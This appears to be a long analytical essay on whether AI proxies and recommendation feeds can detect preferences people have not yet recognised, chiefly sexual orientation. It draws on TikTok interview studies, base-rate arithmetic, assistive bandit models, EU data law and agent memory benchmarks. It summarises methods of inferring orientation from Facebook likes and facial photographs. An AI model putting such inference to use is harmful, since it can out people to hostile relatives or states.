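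The university's announcement says that algorithms are "increasingly" revealing people's identities before they have come out, but one round of interviews can't show an increase. The announcement also doesn't say how many of the 20 "several" refers to. The University of Newcastle's *LGBTQIA+ engagement with 'hybrid spaces' in the Hunter* (2023), apparently the call for participants for this study, invited only LGBTQIA+ people and asked about their use of devices in public places. That was a sensible way to study safety and belonging, the study's subject, but it left out everyone who might have said that the algorithm was wrong.

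One participant, a 25-year-old lesbian, told the researchers that she had used an account without her name to scroll through content while she explored her identity. Another said that anonymity had helped "when I first was figuring out if I was queer or not", as The Advocate's *The first one to know you're gay?* reports. These people already had the question in mind when they went online. Myles, Duguay and Flores Echaiz point out in *Mapping the Social Implications of Platform Algorithms for LGBTQ+ Communities* that LGBTQ+ people were among the first to use the internet to experiment with their identities. If a feed fills with queer videos after someone has gone looking for them, it is responding to her behaviour, even if she remembers the videos as having come first.

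In *Clocked by the App*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Argyle (2024) studied people who say TikTok knew they were queer before they did, though she says "guessed" would be more accurate. She interviewed five people in Canada aged 19 to 26, three of whom she had met at queer events. Participants had to have discovered some part of their queer identity through TikTok and still hold that identity, which excluded anyone who had tried a label because of TikTok and later dropped it. Argyle chose this criterion because she wanted to understand the experiences of people who are queer now, and she acknowledges that her sample was small and unrepresentative.

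Her thesis suggests other ways TikTok could have helped. In 2021, videos spread widely on the app about the "Lesbian Masterdoc", an online document with questions that help women tell attraction to men apart from the feeling that they ought to be attracted to men. A woman who concludes from it that she is a lesbian has learned this from the questions, and the app's data may not have indicated her orientation. TikTok also gained huge numbers of users in early 2020, when lockdowns gave many people more time to think about themselves. Some of those users would have reached the same conclusion that year without the app.

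Some people who say that TikTok knew their orientation also knew a good deal about it themselves. Barrios's song includes the words "I always knew that I wasn't straight". Alayna Joy, the YouTuber whose video first interested Argyle in the subject, already thought she was bisexual when she concluded that she was a lesbian. TikTok may have helped both women settle on a label, but neither account describes an attraction to women that she had failed to notice.

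Ellen Simpson and Bryan Semaan interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ TikTok users in 2020 and found that the feed reflected their identities in some ways and misrepresented them in others. One, a Black student in the American Midwest, got plenty of gay content, but nearly all of it featured white people, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into ‘dual experience’ of LGBTQ users on TikTok*. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) summarises Simpson and Semaan's finding that users felt pigeonholed into conventional queer identities. This resembles the stereotyping in digital twins, where the model captured a person's group but missed much of the individual. A proxy could correctly guess that Ruth is interested in women and still not introduce her to anyone she likes.

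### The people nobody interviewed

All 41 participants in these studies were LGBTQ+, so the studies did not include straight people whose feeds had filled with queer videos. Such people have little reason to write an article about the experience, but Heggestad mentions one in an essay for Xtra Magazine. She is a straight friend whose feed is full of queer content and who knows, "lamentably", that this does not make her queer.

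A worked example shows how much this omission can matter. Suppose that 3% of people have some trait, such as an attraction they haven't recognised, and that a test for it is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. This means that it flags 90% of the people who have the trait and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. Among 10,000 people, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
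| Have the trait | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Don't have it | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,240 | 8,760 | 10,000 |

Only 270 of the 1,240 people flagged, or about 22%, have the trait, even though most people would call this a very good test.

A researcher who interviewed only people with the trait would find that the test had flagged 270 out of 300. Many would tell her, truthfully, that it detected the trait before they recognised it themselves. But her study would leave out everyone the test wrongly flagged, so she would hear the same stories whether there were 970 such people or nine.

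The test would have to clear about 97% of the people without the trait for even half of its flags to be right, and 99.7% of them for nine out of ten to be right.

The result also depends on how common the trait is among the people tested. If 30% have it, 79% of those the same test flags will have it. People already wondering about their orientation may be such a group, so a feed could seem uncannily accurate to them and still be a poor guide for everyone else.

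More evidence helps only if it is independent. A second test of the same quality, given to the 1,240 people flagged, would flag 243 who have the trait and 97 who don't, so about 71% of those flagged by both tests would have it. But if the second test repeats the first, the figure stays at 22%. Heggestad found an example in the WikiHow quiz "Am I Gay?", which asks whether the user's feed contains content from queer creators. A proxy that learned from both the feed and the quiz could easily count the same evidence twice.

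The interviews also include no predictions recorded in advance. Someone who watches short videos for an hour a day will see hundreds of subjects in a month, and because feeds keep trying new ones, nearly everyone will see some queer content. A woman who later comes out may remember those videos and forget the months of videos about weddings, sourdough and Christian parenting. Only a dated record could show whether queer videos became more common in her feed before she recognised her attraction, and whether they increased more than in her straight friends' feeds.

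### Classifiers trained on people who already knew

In *Gaydar* (2009), MIT students Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree predicted men's sexual orientation from their Facebook friendships. They checked the method on ten men they personally knew to be gay but who hadn't said so on Facebook, and it identified all ten. These men already knew they were gay, so the result doesn't show that the method can detect an orientation before the person recognises it. The check also didn't measure how often the method would misidentify straight men.

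Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel worked on a much larger scale in *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable From Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013). About 58,000 American volunteers let the researchers see which pages they had "liked" on Facebook. Given one gay man and one straight man, a model based on these likes could tell which was which 88% of the time. For women, the figure was 75%. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied mostly on ordinary tastes in things like music and television. This result did a lot to establish the idea that harmless-looking data can reveal sensitive facts.

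Yilun Wang and Kosinski caused a much bigger controversy with *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (2018). They used photographs of white Americans from a dating site. In the same kind of two-person comparison, with one photograph of each person, their model was right for 81% of pairs of men and 71% of pairs of women. It did better with five photographs of each. They suggested that prenatal hormones might affect both people's faces and their orientation.

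A model's score on pairs can make it seem much more accurate than it would be in practice, because one person in each pair is always gay. Wang and Kosinski illustrated this themselves with 1,000 men, 70 of whom were gay. Even with five photographs of each man, only 47 of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay actually were.

Critics thought the model was detecting how people present themselves. In *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* (2018), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans about things like make-up, glasses and facial hair. Seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a woman wore eyeshadow, distinguished lesbian from straight women in about 70% of pairs, almost as well as the model did from one photograph. John Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, trained similar models on new dating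 photographs and reached 68% for men and 77% for women. His models also beat chance on images so blurred that little but their overall colours remained. The pattern in dating photographs was therefore real, but much of it may have had little to do with face shape.

For a proxy, the labels are a bigger problem than the photographs. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel took people's orientation from the Facebook field where they stated whom they were interested in, and Wang and Kosinski took it from the sex of the partners people were looking for on the dating site. Everyone the researchers counted as gay had already said so. If Ruth had been in either dataset at 25, she would have been labelled "straight", and a model that guessed otherwise would have been scored as wrong, just as a digital twin would.

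These models may also do worse with people who haven't recognised their orientation. Someone who has come out may change her hair, her friends and the music she listens to, partly so that other gay people will notice. If the models rely on such changes, they will have much less to detect in someone like Harari at 14. These studies don't show how much less, because none of them tested a model on an orientation the person hadn't yet recognised.

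### A study that could settle the question

A convincing test would start with people who call themselves straight and follow them for years. Researchers would first ask them in confidence about their attractions, behaviour and label, and whether they had kept anything from everyone they knew. Their answers would separate many of the withheld preferences from the undiscovered ones. With the participants' consent, the researchers would also collect their viewing histories and calculate a score for each person. They would hide the scores from the participants and from the staff who later interviewed them, because a woman who learned that a computer had flagged her might reconsider her attractions for that reason alone.

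The researchers would then ask the same questions every year or two. At the end they would report how many of the people the model flagged had recognised an attraction to their own sex, how many had not, and how many others had recognised one without being flagged. They should also compare the model with a much simpler method, asking people at the start how sure they are of their label. American teenagers who later changed label had shown more doubt beforehand, so the model would be useful only if its predictions were more accurate than those based on that question.

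The study would have to be large. In the Australian survey, 1.8% of people who called themselves straight used another label four years later, so 10,000 participants would yield about 180 changes. Only some of these would involve an unrecognised attraction, and those who think orientation is stable would disagree with those who think it is fluid about which ones. If the model had flagged Ruth at 25, it might have detected something she already felt or correctly forecast something she didn't feel yet. Her answers at the start would help to show which, but they wouldn't be conclusive.

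TikTok's own recommendations would complicate the results, because a feed full of queer women might help someone recognise an attraction sooner, and perhaps shape it. In the European Union, very large platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Researchers could ask a random half of the participants to use that version and see whether recognition came later or less often.

A quicker but weaker test could use existing histories. People in the European Union can download their data from TikTok, and the histories that Vombatkere and colleagues analysed included when each person viewed each video. Researchers could collect such histories from people who came out recently and from similar people who still call themselves straight, then check whether their feeds differed before the first group came out. They would still have to rely on people's memories of when they first suspected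 they were not straight, but they would have straight users for comparison. None of the TikTok studies described here made this comparison.

Either study would produce a list of people predicted to be gay, which could do them serious harm if it leaked or a government demanded it, whether or not the predictions were correct. That is a good reason to run such a study only where the law protects the participants, and to destroy the individual scores afterwards.

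### When a correct guess does harm

Even if such a study succeeded and a proxy could identify Ruth's attraction at 25, it might still be wrong to act on that information. Ellis's participants worried about queer videos appearing on their phones on a bus, in a café or at work, where other people could see the screen. Some kept several accounts or stopped liking and posting to avoid this. They wanted clearer consent, more privacy by default and a way to leave sensitive content quickly.

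A dating proxy can expose someone more than a feed does, because other people see what it does. If it shows Ruth's profile to women nearby, one of them may be her colleague or her cousin. Ruth might then learn of the proxy's guess about her orientation from her family, and have to explain something she hadn't yet understood herself.

How much this matters depends on where she lives. *Digiqueer criminology and the new LGBTQ+ visibility* (Ellis, 2025) notes that LGBTQ+ people in many jurisdictions face renewed censure and criminalisation, even as others have introduced same-sex marriage. In the worked example, a proxy that acted on every flag would also expose 970 people without the trait to the same suspicion as the 270 who have it, and a hostile parent or police officer is unlikely to consider how often the test flags people wrongly.

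Harari's own story is a reason for caution. If an algorithm had told him at 14 that he was gay, he would have learned that he belonged to a group that everyone around him considered sinful or sick, and he would have had nobody to talk to about it. He says that coming to terms with it took courage and a lot of help from other people. Technology did help him later, when he already knew he was looking for a man. He met his partner in 2002 on one of Israel's first gay dating sites. Earlier knowledge might have spared him some unhappy years, and some of Ellis's participants were glad to have it. A proxy can't predict from viewing data how a person will react.

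At Stanford, Harari also asked what would happen if advertisers or an authoritarian regime received the algorithm's guess and the person did not. Ruth would be in that position if a company stored its guess about her without telling her.

### What EU law says about inferred orientation

European law treats a guess about someone's sexual orientation much like a statement of it. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data about a person's sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The most relevant exceptions are for explicit consent and for information the person has clearly made public.

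The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2022, in case C-184/20, that this protection covers information from which someone could deduce a person's orientation. The head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania had refused to file a declaration of interests, parts of which an ethics commission would publish online. The declaration would have named his or her partner, and readers could have inferred the head's orientation from the name. The Court held that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data.

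On that reasoning, a stored note about Ruth's boyfriend may be sensitive too. Viewing histories are harder to classify, because almost anything a person watches might reveal something about them. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, C-252/21, the Court considered data on people's visits to websites and apps connected with sensitive subjects. It held that the protection can apply whether or not the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. A developer therefore can't defend itself by saying that its software has no field for orientation, or that its guess about Ruth was wrong.

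Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as facial features, to infer a person's sexual orientation. A dating service in Europe could not lawfully run a model like Wang and Kosinski's on its users' photographs.

The GDPR does not cover purely personal activities, so Ruth could probably run an agent on her own computer to guess her orientation, although a company that processed her data for the agent would still have obligations. She could also consent to having a service make the guess, but her consent would have to be informed, which is difficult when she has no idea what the service might find. The service would also have to ask all its users for consent, because if it asked only those whose orientation it had already guessed, the request would reveal the guess.

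## Preferences that appear only when an option is tried or shown

Viewing data can't reveal a preference that appears only when someone tries an option, because until then the preference doesn't affect what they watch. If Ruth's preference at 25 is of this kind, a proxy that decides whom she meets also partly determines what she can learn about herself.

### Helping someone who is still learning

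*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation mathematically. It builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines. He can learn how much each machine pays only by playing it, so testing the others uses up coins he could have played on the best machine he has found so far.

In the assistive version, a person and a machine play together. Each round has three steps:

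1. The person suggests an option, based on what she has enjoyed in earlier rounds.
2. The machine picks an option on the basis of all her suggestions so far, and may overrule her.
3. The person experiences that option and feels the reward. The machine never observes the reward.

Regret is what the pair lose by not picking the best option every time:

$$\bar{R}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

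Here *μ\** is the average reward of the best option, and *μ* with the subscript *a_t* is the average reward of the option the machine picked in round *t*. If the best option averages 0.8 and the machine picks one that averages 0.5 for ten rounds, regret is 10 × 0.3, or 3. Regret here measures missed reward rather than a feeling, so someone who never finds out about the best option can have high regret and still be content.

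### When repeating her choices works

Imagine that the machine plans Ruth's evenings and that the options are the cinema and a climbing gym. Proposition 1 covers people who already know what they like but sometimes slip. In every round they suggest the best option with some fixed probability, and each of the others with a smaller one. The machine picks whatever the person has suggested most often. Its total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the pair go on:

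$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{R}(T)] \le \sum_{i \ne j^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_{j^*}} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

In this formula, *f* is how often she suggests an option, and *j\** is the best option. If Ruth knows she prefers climbing but suggests the cinema one evening in five, and climbing is worth 0.3 more, the limit is 0.3/(√0.8 − √0.2)², or 1.5. Over a lifetime, that equals the value lost by spending five evenings at the cinema instead of climbing.

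Someone who still has to learn what she likes can't expect to do so well. In the ordinary bandit problem, every strategy has regret that keeps growing in at least some cases, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The assistive problem is at least as hard, because the machine can't observe the rewards directly.

Chan and colleagues therefore also use a weaker standard, which they call consistency. It requires the average regret per round to shrink towards zero:

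$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{\bar{R}(T)}{T} = 0$$

Proposition 3 guarantees that a proxy meets this standard by repeating the person's most frequent suggestion, if the person suggests the best option more often than any other. The guarantee therefore depends on the person having already found the best option. Many recommendation systems use a similar rule.

### How a machine can lock in the worse option

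Proposition 4 drops that assumption. The person is a greedy learner, who always suggests the option with the best average result so far. The machine still repeats her most frequent suggestion, and in some cases the pair never reach consistency.

Suppose the cinema is always worth 0.5. Climbing is worth 1 on a good evening and 0 on a bad one, and 80% of climbing evenings are good, so it averages 0.8. Ruth is curious and suggests climbing first. There is a 20% chance that the evening is bad. If it is, her average for climbing is 0, so she suggests the cinema next. She has now suggested each option once, and if the machine breaks ties in favour of her latest suggestion, it picks the cinema. She enjoys the film but learns nothing about climbing from it, so she keeps suggesting the cinema and the machine keeps picking it.

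Because of one bad evening, she loses 0.3 points in every later round. One in five such learners starts this way, so the average loss stays at least 0.06 points per round.

A greedy Ruth would have given up climbing on her own too, so the machine didn't cause her mistake, but Proposition 2 shows that a better machine could have corrected it. That machine tests every option on a schedule, less and less often but without ever stopping. Between tests it picks whatever Ruth has suggested most. The tests make her averages accurate, which makes her suggestions accurate, and they eventually become so rare that they barely lower her average result per round. This works as long as Ruth suggests the option with the best average to date more often than any other.

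At 25, Ruth never suggests women. A proxy that repeats her most frequent choice would show her only men for seven years, and the growing record would look like increasingly strong evidence for a preference nobody had tested.

### Bad choosers who are easy to help

Proposition 5 is more surprising, because it shows that a poor decision-maker can be an ideal person to assist. It concerns a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, for options that either pay 1 or pay nothing:

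$$h_t = \begin{cases} a_{t-1} & \text{if } r_{t-1} = 1 \\ \text{another option at random} & \text{if } r_{t-1} = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here *h* is the person's suggestion, *a* is the option the machine picked, and *r* is the reward. Someone who follows this rule on her own will keep doing badly however long she continues, because she abandons even the best option every time it disappoints her. But the machine can work out from her suggestions exactly how the last round went, since she suggests the same option again only if she enjoyed it. It can therefore use the best possible bandit strategy as though it had observed the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the person and machine together had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unaided strategy.

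A further result sets a minimum on how much information the person's suggestions must carry for the machine to find the best option reliably. In the simulations, learners whose early suggestions carried more information had clearly lower regret when assisted (a correlation of −0.82). If Ruth politely suggests climbing again after every evening at the gym, good or bad, a proxy can learn very little from her suggestions about whether she enjoys it.

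### Explore, observe, exploit

Chan and colleagues also studied a version in which the machine moves first. In each round it either picks an option itself or lets the person choose, and it can learn from her only when it lets her choose. They trained a neural network to play the machine's part, and it learned to act in three phases. It first tried the options about equally often, then let the person choose and observed her choices. For the remaining rounds, it picked the option that seemed to be her favourite.

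The first phase, exploration, appeared only when the researchers trained the machine with a person who was still learning what the options were worth to her. The exploration is for her benefit, because only she can experience the results. If she already knows what everything is worth, more experience won't improve her choices, and the machine can start by watching her. Assuming that a user knows her own preferences therefore removes any reason to show her something new.

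Assuming that people already know their preferences often led to worse results in the main simulations. One type of learner chose the best option so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. She gained about 2.1 points over 50 rounds from a machine trained to help her type of learner, but lost about 4 points with a machine trained on someone who already knew her preferences. For four of the five types of learner, the second kind of machine was worse than no help. Modelling the person as a learner isn't always enough either, since the same learner lost about 2.2 points with a machine trained on a different style of learning.

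All these learners were simple computer programs, and nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles a woman choosing partners. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), suggests that the benefits can be small even when the machine has the right model. It simulated an overcautious person helped by a machine that had an exact model of her caution. When the riskier option was better, the pair averaged 84.1 points and the person alone 82.0, a difference that was not statistically significant, while a player without the bias averaged 100.4. When the safer option was better, the machine's corrections lowered her score from 161.4 to 159.2. The paper treats caution as a bias to remove, but Kate, who booked the old restaurant because she minds risk, might reasonably object that her caution is a preference.

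### One trial in 100 rounds

How much exploring is worthwhile depends on the odds, the value of each option, and the time left. Say Ruth has 100 evenings left. The familiar option is worth 0.5 each evening. An untried one has a 5% chance of being worth 0.8 and is otherwise worth 0.2. She can tell which after one try.

The try itself has an expected value of 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.23, so it costs her 0.5 − 0.23 = 0.27 points compared with a familiar evening. If she turns out to like the new option, she gains 0.3 on each of the remaining 99 evenings. The expected gain is

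$$99 \times 0.05 \times (0.8 - 0.5) \approx 1.49$$

On average, then, she gains about 1.2 points by trying the new option, even though it will probably disappoint her. If a service arranged one try for each of 1,000 such people, 950 would lose 0.3 points each and the other 50 would gain 30 points each. A proxy that always chose what each person would most probably enjoy would never arrange the try, so those 50 would not discover that they preferred the new option.

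The result depends heavily on how long Ruth can enjoy a discovery. With the same 5% chance, trying is worthwhile only if more than 18 evenings remain afterward. With 99 remaining, even a 1% chance is just enough to make trying worthwhile.

Whether the experiment is worthwhile also depends on how much Ruth learns from one try. She might warm to a colleague only after months of working together. If she needed ten tries to tell whether she liked the new option, she would lose 2.7 points on those evenings and could expect to gain only 1.35 over the other 90. The experiment is worthwhile only if she needs five tries or fewer.

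The result reverses if trying the new option is risky enough. Suppose the option is a date with a woman, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a hostile relative finds out. If Ruth would then lose 50 points, as much as all 100 familiar evenings are worth, the average loss from this risk is 5 points, far more than the expected gain of 1.49. Trying the option stops being worthwhile once the extra expected loss exceeds about 1.2 points.

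A proxy can sometimes avoid this problem by showing people an option before they try it. Looking at a few profiles in private might leave Ruth 0.02 points worse off. Even if it revealed the preference to only one in five of the women who had it, the expected gain would be about 0.3 points. But the other four might look, feel nothing, and wrongly conclude that they don't have the preference.

### What the model leaves out

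The machine in the model is allowed to overrule the person without asking. Only the total reward counts, so it makes no difference whether Ruth agreed to go climbing or the machine cancelled her cinema ticket and booked the gym. When the choice is whether to go on a date, Ruth's agreement matters a great deal, and so does that of the other woman, who may not want to be somebody's experiment and whose feelings aren't included in the calculation.

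A proxy could instead ask Ruth in advance whether it may include a few suggestions from outside her usual choices. The schedule in Proposition 2 has an advantage here because it tests every option for everybody. If a dating service did this for every user who agreed, a woman among Ruth's suggestions would not mean that the service had guessed anything about her.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that circumstances never change in their model. Each option has the same average value in round 90 as in round 1, whatever happens in between. A real date can start or end a relationship, and Ruth can't go back and choose again. The model's rewards are also fixed before she tries anything. This assumption fits an untried preference quite well, but an unformed preference has no value yet for a trial to reveal, and some experiences change the person who judges them.

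### Why people stop trying new things

People can miss their own preferences even when no AI is involved. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, modelled someone who learns how much she likes a thing only by consuming it, so each choice brings information as well as enjoyment. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, took up Plott's idea that people have to discover their preferences, and studied what people never try. One of the three had not eaten celeriac until a few years earlier because she assumed it would taste bad, but she liked it when she tried it.

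In their online experiment, 646 people in the United States spent a small budget on bread and ten imaginary fruits. Bread was always available and worth 65 points a unit. Each fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points and was available in only a quarter or half of the rounds. Participants saw a rough estimate of a fruit's value until they bought one, then saw its true value. They were paid real money for their points, so they earned more by finding the best fruits.

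Only 15.9% of people who played 10 rounds tried every item, compared with 50.2% of those who played 20. Lack of opportunity explains some of the failure to try everything, but not most of it in the longer game, where 85% of players saw every item on sale at some point. Three-quarters of players in the longer game bought nothing new in the last five rounds.

Their beliefs also became too pessimistic. For example, two fruits might both be worth 70 points. If people guess that the first is worth 85, they buy it and learn its true value. If they guess that the second is worth 50, they buy bread instead and never correct the guess. By the end of the longer game, participants undervalued the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points on average, although the initial guesses had been roughly right on average.

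About a third of the participants had tried every fruit that looked better than bread, but had missed at least one that was better. Such people have little reason to try anything else, so their choices look settled. A proxy that learned from those choices would infer that they preferred bread to a fruit they would have liked more. Stable behaviour, such as Ruth's seven years of dating men, is therefore weaker evidence that people know what they prefer than is usually assumed.

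Participants lost fairly little as a result. In the last round of the longer game, they still earned 95.4% of the maximum possible. Some of the shortfall also came from plain mistakes, since in 21% of their choices people bought something they knew was worth less than another item on sale. Delaney and colleagues expect bigger losses with houses, jobs and life partners, which people can't sample one unit at a time. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't test it. The researchers also assigned the values of the fruits, so the results show how people search for preferences that already exist, but don't show whether people's own preferences exist before they try something.

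*A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025), a later paper without an experiment, works out when people are least likely to discover a preference, including when they are impatient, risk-averse or poor, and when the option is rare, expensive or unappealing at first. For a straight-identifying woman in a hostile town, a relationship with a woman is rare, likely to bring her social penalties, and probably unappealing at first, so the theory predicts that she would hardly ever discover that she wanted one.

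### Preferences that appear when an agent mentions something

Shopping raises the same problem on a much smaller scale. A runner may not know that some shoes contain a carbon-fibre plate until an assistant mentions it, and may then decide she wants one. *ACCORD* (2026) calls this a triggered preference and tests whether AI agents can bring them out.

The benchmark has 100 shopping scenarios, set in a simulated shop with over a million products, and 100 travel scenarios, in which the agent makes two to four bookings. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 plays the user, following a script. The simulated user holds some preferences from the start but reveals them only if the agent asks. Others are flexible, and some are impossible to meet, such as a colour that is out of stock, so the agent has to negotiate a substitute. The user reveals a triggered preference only when the agent names the specific feature, and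 deflects general questions about what else she would like.

Five models were each tested with two prompts. The standard prompt required the agent to write a short rationale before each action. The uncertainty prompt also required it to declare whether it was unsure about any relevant preference. If it was unsure, it had to speak to the user before doing anything else; otherwise it had to act. The table gives the average score for each kind of preference in the tasks the agent completed. A score of 1 means the purchase or booking always satisfied that kind of preference.

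| Model | Shopping: held but unmentioned, standard prompt | Shopping: triggered, standard prompt | Shopping: triggered, uncertainty prompt | Travel: triggered, standard prompt | Travel: triggered, uncertainty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
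| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Across both prompts, the shopping agents scored between 0.71 and 0.84 on preferences that the user held but hadn't mentioned, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on triggered preferences, which appear only when the user is shown an option. An agent can learn someone's shoe size by recognising that it doesn't know it and asking. But to learn whether they would want the carbon-fibre plate, the agent has to come across it in the shop and think it worth mentioning to someone who has shown no interest in it.

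This may be why the uncertainty prompt helped so little. It encourages models to ask questions, but the user can't answer a question about a preference she hasn't formed. The weaker models asked too many questions. Llama finished 96% of its travel tasks with the standard prompt but only 23% with the uncertainty prompt. GPT-5.1's triggered score in shopping rose from 0.18 to 0.30, but the shopping test contains only about 35 triggered preferences, so the gain is roughly four preferences.

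The travel results don't really support *ACCORD*'s claim that triggered preferences are the hardest kind in both settings. With the standard prompt, three of the five models scored slightly lower on preferences that were impossible to meet than on triggered ones. In the travel setting, agents also choose among only about 14 options for each booking, and just one satisfies everything the user wants. An agent that finds this option for other reasons satisfies the triggered preference too, even if it never mentions the feature.

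The simulated users, played by GPT-5.1, were also unreliable. In checks of the script, they revealed a triggered preference in only 78% of the shopping cases and 75% of the travel cases where they should have. Some agents therefore did the right thing and got no response. This lowers the scores, but it can't explain a shopping score of 0.2. The five models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon might do considerably better.

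A good score on *ACCORD* doesn't show whether an agent helped someone discover a preference or talked her into it, because the benchmark treats every triggered preference as worth satisfying. If the agent never mentions the carbon-fibre plate, the runner buys ordinary shoes and goes away satisfied, yet the benchmark counts this as a failure. That is defensible if she would have been happier with the plate, for the same reason that missing the best fruit is a loss. But a salesman can also make people want things they would have been better off not knowing about.

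### Experience also dates the profile

Once someone has tried something new, her stored profile may be out of date. The best human data on this come from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark behind OpenClaw's rules for superseded preferences. The study followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, each person described a new experience they had planned, chose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale, then rated the same six again two weeks later.

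Of 470 experiences that went ahead, 17.5% were followed by a change of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings. With a threshold of two points, 46% were. These are big changes for two weeks, but ratings also change when nothing has happened. The plans that fell through could have shown how much, but the 17.5% figure leaves them out. The participants were also unusual, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

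To build their benchmark, Li and colleagues generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One user enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never says so. The model has to pick the reply that suits her best from five, one of which fits her old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. When models were wrong about a preference that had changed, they picked the reply that fit the old one 29% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been spread evenly, the figure would have been 25%.

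That excess is real but modest, and the models also did poorly on unchanged preferences. This is partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had got wrong without the history. A smaller test gives clearer evidence. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, and the models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. The models had found the event but hadn't inferred how it changed the user's preference.

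It is less clear that AI proxies should always update a person's preferences after a new experience. When Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions. The intended answers are therefore reasonable guesses about what someone would want after such an event. But a real chief executive may still enjoy Socratic discussion, and in the human data most new experiences were not followed by large changes. An assistant that rewrote its profile of a user after every promotion or holiday would replace outdated preferences with stereotypes about what people want after those events.

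Sometimes the inference is much safer. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant shouldn't then recommend cycling, even though the user never said she had stopped. The benchmark has 400 such cases, each tested with three questions. One asks whether the old fact still holds, another assumes that it does, and a third asks for help that depends on it, such as a plan for this week's commute. The best model got 55.2% right overall. Models often accepted a false premise in the user's question, and some that could find the new information didn't act on it. If Ruth at 32 mentions that she and her girlfriend are looking for a flat, an assistant with "straight" in its memory might likewise keep relying on that label.

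The design of an agent's memory can help it keep up with changing preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a simulated user whose tastes in food change over a series of tasks. One agent kept a running summary, removing spicy food and pork and adding Cantonese dishes. Another searched old records for whatever resembled the current request, so it couldn't demote a preference that had lapsed. The first agent did better, though this is one user's case. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), each user revises five preferences over four simulated months and 99 sessions because of what the assistant has done, a cause of change that matters especially for proxies.

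Many other tests still reward an assistant for sticking to what the user said. *BeliefShift* (2026) criticises earlier memory benchmarks for assuming that a fact stated once stays true indefinitely. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, argues that preference benchmarks treat stronger adherence as strictly better and that none credits an agent for correctly declining to apply a lapsed preference. The survey overlooks *STALE*, which does something close to that for facts and routines. But the criticism applies to OpenAI's adherence figure of 71.3%, and would also apply to a dating proxy whose developer measured success by how faithfully it followed Ruth's setting from age 25.

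## Which self a proxy should serve when the person changes

If Ruth's proxy still follows the setting she chose at 25, it serves her younger self. Showing her women from the start would have served the person she is at 32, but it would have imposed somewhat on the younger Ruth, who hadn't asked to see any. Better records can't settle which self should come first, because a proxy has to act before the change as well as after it.

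### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that the common method of picturing how each option would turn out and asking how much you would like it can't work for some of the most important choices in life. Her main example is whether to have a first child. Under decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, a person gives each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and picks the act with the highest total. Someone who wants to decide by what parenthood would be like for her must therefore assign a value to that experience, which Paul thinks she can't do.

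To explain why, Paul uses Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room since birth and has learned every scientific fact about colour. Mary learns what seeing red is like only when she leaves the room and sees it. Until then, Paul adds, she can't know whether it will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, for example by replacing their core preferences. For most people, having a first child is transformative in both ways.

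Cautious decision rules don't avoid the problem. One such rule is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad, but a person can't apply it until she knows how bad each worst outcome would be.

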